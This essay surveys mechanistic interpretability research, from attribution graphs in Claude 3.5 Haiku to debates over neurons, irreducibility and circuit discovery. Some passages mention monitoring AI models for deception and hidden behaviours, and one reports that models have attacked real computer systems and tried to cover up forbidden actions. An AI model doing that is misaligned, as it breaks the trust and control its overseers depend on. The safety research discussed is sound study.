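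Learning how aspirin works helped researchers explain why a small daily dose can be enough to help prevent heart attacks. Aspirin permanently disables an enzyme in platelets, the blood cells that form clots, and platelets can't make more of it. A few doctors had already tried aspirin to prevent heart attacks around 1950, after noticing that it made patients bleed more, but it took large trials to show that it worked.

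Drug companies also made a mistake by relying on the mechanism. The enzyme comes in two main forms, one of which helps protect the stomach while the other contributes more to inflammation. Companies designed drugs to block only the second form, hoping to relieve pain without harming the stomach. Merck began selling one of these drugs, Vioxx, in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 after a trial found that long-term use roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes, probably because the second form also helps make a substance that prevents clots.

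The theory behind Vioxx was correct about pain but left out another effect of the enzyme the drug blocks. An explanation of a neural network can have a similar gap. For example, an attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it may correctly describe what a feature does on that prompt but miss what it does on others.

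## How much of a large language model can be explained today?

Researchers can partly explain how a large language model answers some short prompts, but nobody can explain a whole model. Lindsey and colleagues conducted one of the most detailed studies, tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, handles several simple tasks. Since that study, two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. Other researchers have argued that models were never as complicated as they looked.

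### From Dallas to Austin

Amodei's Dallas and Austin example comes from this study. Asked to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or memorised the answer from a similar sentence. The attribution graph showed signs of both, with a path through Texas and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

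To test the middle step, Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas, and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, as expected from the graph.

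### A rhyme chosen in advance

The researchers also gave the model a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The team had set out to show that the model writes word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

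When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same changes had no effect at other positions in the text. The planned word also influenced the words leading up to it, such as "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit.

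Lindsey and colleagues repeated the test on 25 other poems, and 70% of the time the model ended its line with the word they had inserted. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan, or their dictionary had no features for some of the planned words.

### Adding 36 and 59

The model adds two-digit numbers by combining two calculations. To add 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives roughly 92. Another set uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

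The feature for "6 plus 9" also turned up in unexpected places, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, here 1995, and the model used the feature to predict that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998.

Addition is also unusually easy to study because researchers can try every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and see when each feature is active. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, they found mistakes in labels they had based on sample texts. For example, they had thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be much less reliable for subjects such as refusing a request, where nobody can list all the possible inputs.

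The model's method of addition is perhaps the closest the study comes to a lesson for people. It is easy to explain, and anyone could use it to check a sum, but it is no better than carrying the 1. The study's surprising findings were about how the model works, and the facts the model used were already familiar.

### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues warn that they chose their examples because the method worked on them. They estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they say, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

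The work is also slow. Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, a trained person can identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and the overall picture in an hour or two, although tests to confirm it take longer.

An attribution graph usually explains the choice of a single word. At two hours a word, explaining a 1,000-word answer would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Not every word needs explaining, but it isn't always obvious beforehand which ones matter, and many models now write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Researchers hope that AI systems can do some of this work.

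### What the graphs leave out

The graphs rely on transcoders, which don't copy the model exactly. The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 of them active per token. Its reconstruction error, relative to the size of the original outputs, was 21.7%. For a much smaller 18-layer model, a dictionary of 10 million features had an error of 11.5%.

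The 21.7% error may contain the part of the computation that matters, so the features don't necessarily explain the other 78.3% of the model's behaviour. In one test, a user asked for a program to steal passwords but disguised the request with scrambled capitals and spelling. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace how it had recognised the request as harmful, because almost everything in the graph for the scrambled words was unexplained error.

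Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but they may need to be very large. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3% of them. However, nobody has counted the concepts, and the estimate assumes that a model's knowledge divides neatly into them.

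The graphs also treat attention patterns as given, which can leave out the most interesting step. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(B)". It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, but they could only guess how the attention layers use them.

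Inactive features are a problem too, because a graph normally shows only active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for declining to answer that are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, but an invented one such as "Michael Batkin" does not. A familiar name can still suppress them when the model has little other information about the person, and the model then produces a made-up answer. To explain this kind of error, researchers have to notice that the features for declining are inactive. They found this circuit by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

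### Features that depend on the dictionary

Even the features researchers find may partly reflect how they trained the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and these became more specific as the dictionary grew. Sometimes a narrow feature also takes over part of a broader one, which can leave an odd feature, such as one for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles.

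Some features also change when researchers train the same kind of dictionary again, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found with transcoders. One dictionary might have a single feature for all American cities, while another has separate features for New York and the rest. Both could reconstruct the model's activations about equally well, so researchers couldn't tell from the reconstruction error which division, if either, the model uses.

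This is a particular problem for anyone looking for knowledge that machines have and humans don't. If a feature matches no human concept, it could be a new idea or an odd way of dividing up familiar ones. A sensible first check would be to train a second dictionary and see whether the feature reappears. If it doesn't, it is less likely to be one of the model's own concepts.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the penalty on active features also encourages these transcoders to miss steps in the middle layers. Suppose a model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. A transcoder that goes straight from Dallas to Austin can produce the same output with fewer active features, so it gets a lower penalty. This is why it was important that the Sacramento test changed the Texas step in the original model.

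Ameisen and colleagues measured the difference more generally by making the same changes to the replacement and the original model. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences then grew with each layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for the long chains that would make up most of a complete explanation.

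### The critics' record

Two months after the Haiku study, Hendrycks and Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the returns from more than a decade of interpretability research had been "roughly nonexistent". They described a series of methods that had caused excitement and then disappointed, including saliency maps. In another case, researchers thought they had found what a neuron in the language model BERT responds to, but with a different collection of texts, the neuron seemed to respond to something else instead.

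They also discussed a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but those components did worse when the researchers slightly changed the task's format. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the explanation was only partial and that other parts of the model must also be involved.

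Their most recent example was the sparse autoencoder. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving research on sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. Sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The Chinchilla result is the more worrying one for learning from models. If an explanation stops working when the format changes, people who study it would learn something narrower than what the model learned. The failure to detect harmful intent matters less, because people already have that concept and can label examples of it, which gives a classifier trained on those labels an obvious advantage. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to be useful when nobody knows what to label, and this test didn't measure that.

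"Roughly nonexistent" also seems too harsh. In the Sacramento and rhyming experiments, researchers correctly predicted how a commercial model would behave after they changed its internals. But Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that researchers have often announced what a neuron or circuit does and later found exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying broad patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking every molecule.

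### An MRI for AI

Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding partly to Amodei, who had predicted a month earlier that interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. By this he meant a reliable way to diagnose problems, such as a tendency to deceive, in even very advanced models. He also set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

A tool could meet these goals without explaining much of the model. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the brain works, and Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that an MRI can't trace a person's thoughts neuron by neuron. So even if Amodei's forecast comes true, people may be unable to extract the knowledge in a model.

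*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, whose interpretability team has since moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, and judges its methods by whether they measurably help. Nanda had earlier led the study that reverse-engineered modular addition, so he changed direction after seeing full explanation nearly succeed on a small network.

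### Were neurons the right parts after all?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed hopeless to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation was superposition, but the paper also showed that a neuron might respond to unrelated things for a simpler reason.

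Suppose that a text always has one of four equally likely features, A, B, C or D, and that each one determines the next word. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. If it is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two. The average losses are

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

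The second is lower, so training favours the mixed neuron even if A and B have nothing in common.

In October 2026, Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern models are much easier to understand than this suggests. He had helped discover the best-known evidence for superposition, the car feature that spreads across dog neurons in InceptionV1, but now thinks that he and Olah misread it. If the network were storing the car feature among the dog neurons, later neurons would have to read that combination back out, and he says that none do.

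Another famous neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now says that it detects a V shape common to both. He argues that neurons in language models often start by detecting one pattern and extend to related ones during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected two unrelated patterns.

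Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative direction of a neuron's output, and he counts the two separately. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand another 2% to 4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

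He attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, but the standard used also matters. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how weak an activation must be before researchers ignore it and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one thing or several.

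### Testing the neurons

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined a Qwen model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and another model used them to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage.

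That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison was with random text, which is rarely about the *Titanic*. A harder test was to switch a neuron off and replace its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

Anthropic has published evidence that supports the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires on two seemingly unrelated topics, the Gospels and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

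This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, since a neuron that contributes one concept at a time could still contribute different ones on different texts. The tool Shone and Dunlap used to read the contributions, the J-lens, may also favour familiar ideas. It estimates how a small change inside the model would affect the words the model produces later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that removes some of the noise. Both versions give their results as words, so they are least suited to finding a concept that has no word.

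Earlier comparisons of neurons and learned features disagree. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on every measure in the study, including interpretability. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a description using neurons can be as sparse as one using sparse autoencoders. The studies used different models and measures, so they don't settle whether neurons or learned features are better.

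### If the neurons are clean

If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a model without first training a second network to approximate it. That would remove the reconstruction error, and the parts they study would no longer depend on how someone trained a dictionary. Researchers studying the same model would examine the same neurons and could build on one another's descriptions, as biologists do with the named neurons of *C. elegans*. The neurons of two different models still wouldn't correspond to each other, and researchers would still have to explain attention.

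They would also have to explain how the neurons work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons, because it has far more of them.

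Even in the Qwen model that Goodfire studied, the remaining 7.8% is 320 neurons in each layer. A model with 40 such layers would use 12,800 neurons to choose one token. A reader could understand each one and still not follow what they do together, just as Jonas and Kording knew what each transistor in their microprocessor did but couldn't recover how the chip worked.

This may be why estimates of how much people understand differ so much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center has written that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to the same news report. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that have a main job he can identify, while Hilton is describing the model's workings as a whole, so both could be right. Hilton's organisation also has an unusually strict standard for explaining a network. Chris Potts of Stanford University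 said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

If short descriptions in ordinary language fit 90% of the poles, most single neurons probably represent things people already have words for. Any knowledge unique to the model would then have to be in combinations of neurons or among the few neurons that nobody can describe. In a model with a million neurons, and so two million poles, 2% to 4% of the poles would still be 40,000 to 80,000 candidates. Some of them could be noise, but the list would be much shorter than the one researchers have now.

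### The most capable models

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights, such as the open model Kimi K3, but leaves the details to other work. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) thinks at least some of the results should hold for the leading companies' own models, but notes that outsiders can't check because the designs are secret. Most of the detailed measurements since the Haiku study come from open models with at most a few tens of billions of weights.

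Some of the new methods are already useful without a full explanation of the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used single neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

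Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on practical work of this kind. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but had shifted over the past year towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months. It shifted partly because models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator needs to know what influenced one decision, which is a much smaller question than how the model works.

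Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People can therefore learn less from the text it produces, which makes tools for reading a model's internals more necessary. Those tools also have more to explain than they did in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they already failed on three-quarters of the prompts.

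## Are some networks beyond human understanding in principle?

Better tools and more labour might overcome many of the obstacles described so far. But some writers think the largest networks are too big, too complex or too alien for people ever to understand. Researchers have also proved a few limits on explanation mathematically. Some of this work limits the kind of explanation people should expect, but none of it shows that they can't learn from networks.

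### A terabyte and a paragraph

The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could distil the model's behaviour into about a paragraph of text, which would take up less than a kilobyte and be a billion times smaller. They argue that if this were possible, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

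Hendrycks and Hiscott worry that summaries leave out rare cases. Suppose ten rules cover 90% of a model's inputs, and the other 10% consists of 10,000 unusual situations that each need their own rule. Someone who learned the ten rules would predict the model correctly 90% of the time but would know only 0.1% of its rules. The missing rules matter for safety because models are often most dangerous in unusual situations.

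But a large network can have a short explanation. Nanda's arithmetic network had more than 200,000 weights, and a formula with five frequencies predicted the right answers better than the network did. Many of a language model's weights may store facts, like the entries in a phone book. A paragraph can explain how to look up an entry even though it can't contain them all.

Explanations can also be long, as they are in biology, which no single person knows in full. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe how biologists nest one mechanism inside another. Someone studying a brain circuit can treat the firing of a neuron as a simple event, while someone else can explain the firing by the channels that let charged particles through the neuron's membrane. Neither level is the only real one, so Williams and colleagues reject Hendrycks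 and Hiscott's charge that mechanistic research is reductionist. They also doubt that a network has one correct division into parts, since the best division for controlling a model's output may not be the best one for detecting deception.

This only works if the parts are independent enough for people to study them separately, and it isn't clear that training produces such parts. It also doesn't shorten the list of 10,000 rare cases. Anyone who wants to guarantee a model's behaviour has to deal with all of them, but a single new rule about a disease could be worth learning even if nobody ever read the rest. The compression argument is therefore much stronger against explaining whole models than against learning from them.

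It would still be a serious problem if a network outperformed people only because of thousands of small corrections with no idea in common. Hendrycks and Hiscott note that human skill can be like this too. A driver who picks one parking space over another often can't say why, because too many small things influenced the choice. People can learn such skills through practice, as the grandmasters may have done with AlphaZero's puzzles, but there may be no short statement of the skill to teach.

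### Air without molecules

Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that researchers are wrong to start with individual parts and should begin with broad patterns, as meteorologists do. In a complex system, a huge number of parts interact weakly, and the whole does things that the parts don't do alone. They note that a model often behaves much as before after researchers remove entire layers, and conclude that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them.

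This works extremely well for a gas. A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but its pressure follows from a short formula:

$$P = \frac{NkT}{V}$$

Here $N$ is the number of molecules, $T$ is the temperature, $V$ is the volume and $k$ is a constant. The formula leaves out what each molecule is doing because there are so many of them, all behaving in much the same way, that their differences average out.

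Not every complex system has such a formula. *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), an essay signed "Peter", quotes ecologists who compare a gas with a forest. They can roughly predict the forest's mix of species, but not which tree will fill a particular gap, because that depends on what is growing nearby. A language model may be more like the forest. Its features for Texas and for rabbits have different functions, so averaging over them would lose most of what matters.

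Even when simple laws exist, somebody has to find them. Weather forecasters calculate the pressure, temperature and wind in many small boxes of air rather than following molecules. They can do this because physicists worked out that these were the right quantities and tested the equations that connect them. Nobody has found equivalent quantities and equations for neural networks.

Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. For example, researchers might compare a model's activations when it is being honest with those when it is being dishonest. The difference gives them a direction, called a steering vector, which they can add to later activations to make the model more honest.

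A steering vector can work without being the direction the model uses. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers read only the first. Adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) then have exactly the same effect on the output. If that effect is to make the model more honest, someone who found (1, 5) might think the second number had something to do with honesty. *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that under realistic conditions, a model's behaviour is not enough to single out one steering vector. Assuming that the vector is sparse can help, as can testing in several environments. High-level descriptions therefore need as much checking as circuits do.

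Like a probe, the method also needs examples of a concept that people already have, so it is poorly suited to finding new ones.

### Systems that have to run

An astronomer can calculate the Earth's position millions of years from now without working through every day in between. In his essay, Peter argues that advanced AI systems probably won't allow such shortcuts. He calls a system "computationally irreducible" if the only way to find out its future is to run it or simulate every step. He argues that AI agents resemble ecosystems and brains, which seem to be irreducible, but he doesn't prove that AI agents are too.

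A pattern called Rule 30 helps show what irreducibility would rule out. It starts with a row of white squares with one black square among them. Each new row depends on the row above it. A square becomes black if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The square above and to its left is black.
- The square directly above it, or the one above and to its right, is black.

If 1 stands for black and 0 for white, the first four rows are 1, 111, 11001 and 1101111, leaving out the white squares on either side. The pattern soon looks disorderly. If it has no shortcut, the only way to find the millionth row is to work out all the rows before it. But anyone who has read the rule knows exactly how the pattern arises, so people can understand a mechanism even when irreducibility prevents them from quickly predicting its results.

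Similarly, the ecologists in Peter's essay say they can often explain what an ecosystem did, even though they couldn't have predicted it.

Even when we know the rule, the shortest explanation of why a particular square in the millionth row is black may be the whole calculation. Some of a network's answers could be like this. We can run the network in a moment to see what it will answer, but there might be no simpler explanation of why it gave that answer than the full computation.

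In the essay's comments, a reader named Erik replied that useful predictions don't have to be detailed. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's moves without running it, but someone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Peter agreed that broad predictions are possible but expected them to be limited in scope. Another commenter objected that predictability is a matter of degree. Chemists can often predict results in conditions they haven't tested, while ecologists often can't, and nobody knows yet which field interpretability will resemble.

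Peter's main cautionary example from history is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion European effort to build a predictive model of the brain. Peter blames its failure on irreducibility, but a commenter who had worked in neuroscience thought mismanagement and unrealistic goals could just as well have caused it. One failed project with several possible causes is weak evidence about neural networks.

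### Can a machine's ideas be too strange for people?

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?* (2022), the physicist Matthew Schwartz expects people to understand a shrinking share of what machines can do. Schwartz's example is the top quark, a particle that breaks up almost instantly into a spray of others. Physicists traditionally identify it by looking for signs in the spray, such as evidence of another particle, the W boson. A network trained on simulated data, without being given the theory, identifies top quarks significantly better.

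Researchers have tried to explain this by finding a few meaningful quantities that the network might be using. According to Schwartz, the network always outperforms those quantities alone, and its power comes from that gap, which Schwartz predicts "will only increase with time".

One way to measure this would be to calculate how much of the network's advantage people can recover:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the extracted rule} - \text{accuracy of the old method}}{\text{accuracy of the network} - \text{accuracy of the old method}}$$

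If the old method is right 80% of the time, the network 90% and the extracted rule 88%, people have recovered 8 of the network's 10 extra points, or 80% of the gain. If a better network later reaches 98% and the best rule anyone can extract from it reaches 92%, the share falls to 12 of 18 points, or 67%. Schwartz would be right about the gap, but people would have learned more from the second network than from the first.

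Schwartz's graph compares the number of connections in animal brains with the number of weights in language models, but doesn't measure the gap over time. Schwartz estimated that the number of weights was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, models would have grown from the 540 billion weights of Google's PaLM in 2022 to more than 5,000 trillion by 2026. The largest open models have trillions, although the leading companies keep theirs secret. AI has become far more capable in the meantime, so the number of weights is a poor measure of how hard a model's ideas are to understand.

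A rule extracted from a network sometimes predicts better than the network itself. The law of gravity that Lemos and colleagues extracted from their network, for example, predicted orbits more accurately than the network did. However, planetary orbits follow an unusually simple law, and the particles produced when a top quark decays may not follow one as simple.

Schwartz also suggests that machines could use concepts that people can never understand. Physicists value symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics the same, partly because they make those laws easier for people to grasp. Machines may have more powerful concepts, and Schwartz thinks expecting them to explain these to us would be like expecting to teach calculus to a cat.

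Schwartz was replying to Mario Krenn and colleagues, who had argued that a machine that understands something should be able to explain it to a person. The two sides partly disagree about what "understanding" means. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, adopt a standard from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, under which scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose typical consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. For example, someone who understands gravity knows that a planet further from the sun takes longer to go round it.

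Krenn and colleagues turned this standard into a test of whether a machine can teach. By that test, a machine that predicts perfectly but can't teach anyone doesn't understand. The test therefore can't rule out the kind of machine that worries Schwartz, one with valuable skills that people can't learn. Krenn and Champion also say the test doesn't scale. *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* proposes a way to quantify how much understanding passes from teacher to student, which could make the disagreement easier to settle.

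Krenn's research may be better evidence than the definition. His group writes programs that design quantum physics experiments, including some that no physicist had been able to find. The researchers usually needed weeks to understand why a design worked. In 2021 they introduced Theseus, a program that represents each experiment as a graph (points joined by lines) and removes everything unnecessary. They could then usually understand the designs immediately. In one case they saw why a design worked and extended it to a more general kind of quantum entanglement.

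Much of the difficulty had therefore come from how the solutions were presented. Schwartz similarly notes that good notation has been enormously valuable in physics, which counts against the claim that some concepts will stay out of reach forever. People who can't follow an idea today might follow it once somebody invents a better way to write it down. But Krenn's programs built experiments from components that physicists already understood, while a network's internal concepts may have no familiar components.

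The comparison with a cat is also misleading in one respect, because a cat can't follow any step of a calculus proof, while a person can check any single multiplication in a network and leave the rest to a computer. Checking steps isn't enough for understanding by de Regt's standard, which requires people to see the consequences without calculating. So the ideas most likely to be out of reach are ones with too many parts to hold in mind at once, rather than ones with a step nobody could follow. Nobody knows how many useful ideas are like that. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* accepts that AI may one day represent parts of nature that people can't, but argues that scientists should still get as much insight from it as possible.

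### Searching for the smallest circuit

Researchers often explain a behaviour by looking for a small set of neurons that gives the same answer as the whole network. A network with 300 neurons has $2^{300}$ possible sets, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, so nobody can try them all. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer search could avoid this problem.

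They proved that many versions of the task are NP-hard, even in simple networks made only of layers of ordinary neurons. A method that quickly solved every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. Settling for a circuit that is guaranteed to be close to the smallest doesn't generally help, because many of the approximate versions are also too hard.

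These proofs are about the worst case, so they cover every possible network, including ones whose weights were chosen to make the search as hard as possible. Crew scheduling is also NP-hard, but airlines do it every day because the schedules they need are rarely the hardest ones and don't have to be perfect. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may also have structure that makes them easier to search. But nobody has shown that they do, so a method that has worked on some networks isn't guaranteed to work on the next.

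Adolfi and colleagues also found an easier target, the quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right answer and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. To find one, a researcher can put the neurons in any order and remove the first half, then remove more if the answer stays the same or put some back if it changes. Halving the range each time finds a point where removing one more neuron changes the answer. In a network with 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests, assuming removing everything would change the answer. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

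The smallest circuit isn't necessarily the best explanation. Bushnaq's account of why a model continues "The princess lost" with "her" used only six pieces of the model, and it failed once some of the other pieces were active again.

### Two explanations for one network

Even a perfect search might not find a single correct explanation of a network's behaviour. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they analyse it. It calls this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

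A network with two inputs is enough to show how this can happen. Each input, $x$ and $y$, is either 0 or 1, and the network computes

$$A = \max(0,\ x+y), \qquad B = \max(0,\ x+y-1), \qquad \text{output} = A - 2B$$

| Inputs that are 1 | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A logician might say that A detects "at least one", B detects "both", and the output means "at least one but not both". Someone who knows binary arithmetic might say that A is the total, B is the digit to carry, and the output is the digit left over, since 1 + 1 is written 10 in binary. Both explanations cover every neuron and every possible input.

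An intervention can distinguish the arithmetic account from the logical one. If a researcher forces A to 3 while B stays at 1, the output is 3 − 2 = 1. The arithmetic account predicts this, but the logical account predicts 0 because both detectors are on. However, the network never gets into this state by itself, so it isn't obvious that the test should decide which explanation is right.

The choice of explanation matters when someone applies what they learned from the network elsewhere. Two people could both explain the same network perfectly and still disagree about the next problem. For example, if three inputs are all 1, the "exactly one" rule gives 0, but the binary total is 11, so the digit left after carrying is 1.

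*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (2026) builds on a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues, who studied this problem in networks trained on logical rules. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't single out one explanation either, because several algorithms could fit, sometimes in more than one place.

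This result depends on what counts as a good fit. Stricter tests can eliminate some explanations, as happened when Wu and colleagues compared accounts of the networks that multiply shuffles. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) notes that the field still has no precise definition of a valid interpretation. Rival explanations could be easier or harder to rule out in large networks, which have many more behaviours for an explanation to match but also many more parts from which to build a rival.

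Williams and colleagues wouldn't find this very troubling, because they think different descriptions can serve different purposes. That seems reasonable if the explanations agree about everything that matters to the user. A biologist who gets two incompatible hypotheses from one model can test both in the laboratory. But if there are thousands of hypotheses, the model has hardly narrowed the search.

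### How short can a proof be?

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests measuring how well people understand a network by how short a proof of its accuracy they can write. The study used 151 small transformers that picked the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

The networks did this by giving more attention to larger numbers and then copying whatever got the most attention. A number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number 1 smaller. For example, if the numbers were 3, 15, 20 and 21, a network would give about 77% of its attention to 21 and nearly all the rest to 20. Copying was less reliable for the smallest numbers, but this mattered only if all four numbers were very small, which happens about once in 8,000 sequences.

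Someone with no explanation could still prove a network's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. The researchers used what they knew about the mechanism to write shorter proofs, each of which guarantees a minimum accuracy. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Approximate number of calculations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
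| Check each path through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the unexplained parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking the paths separately made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the researchers understood something real about the networks. Even shorter proofs required more understanding, but their guarantees were much weaker.

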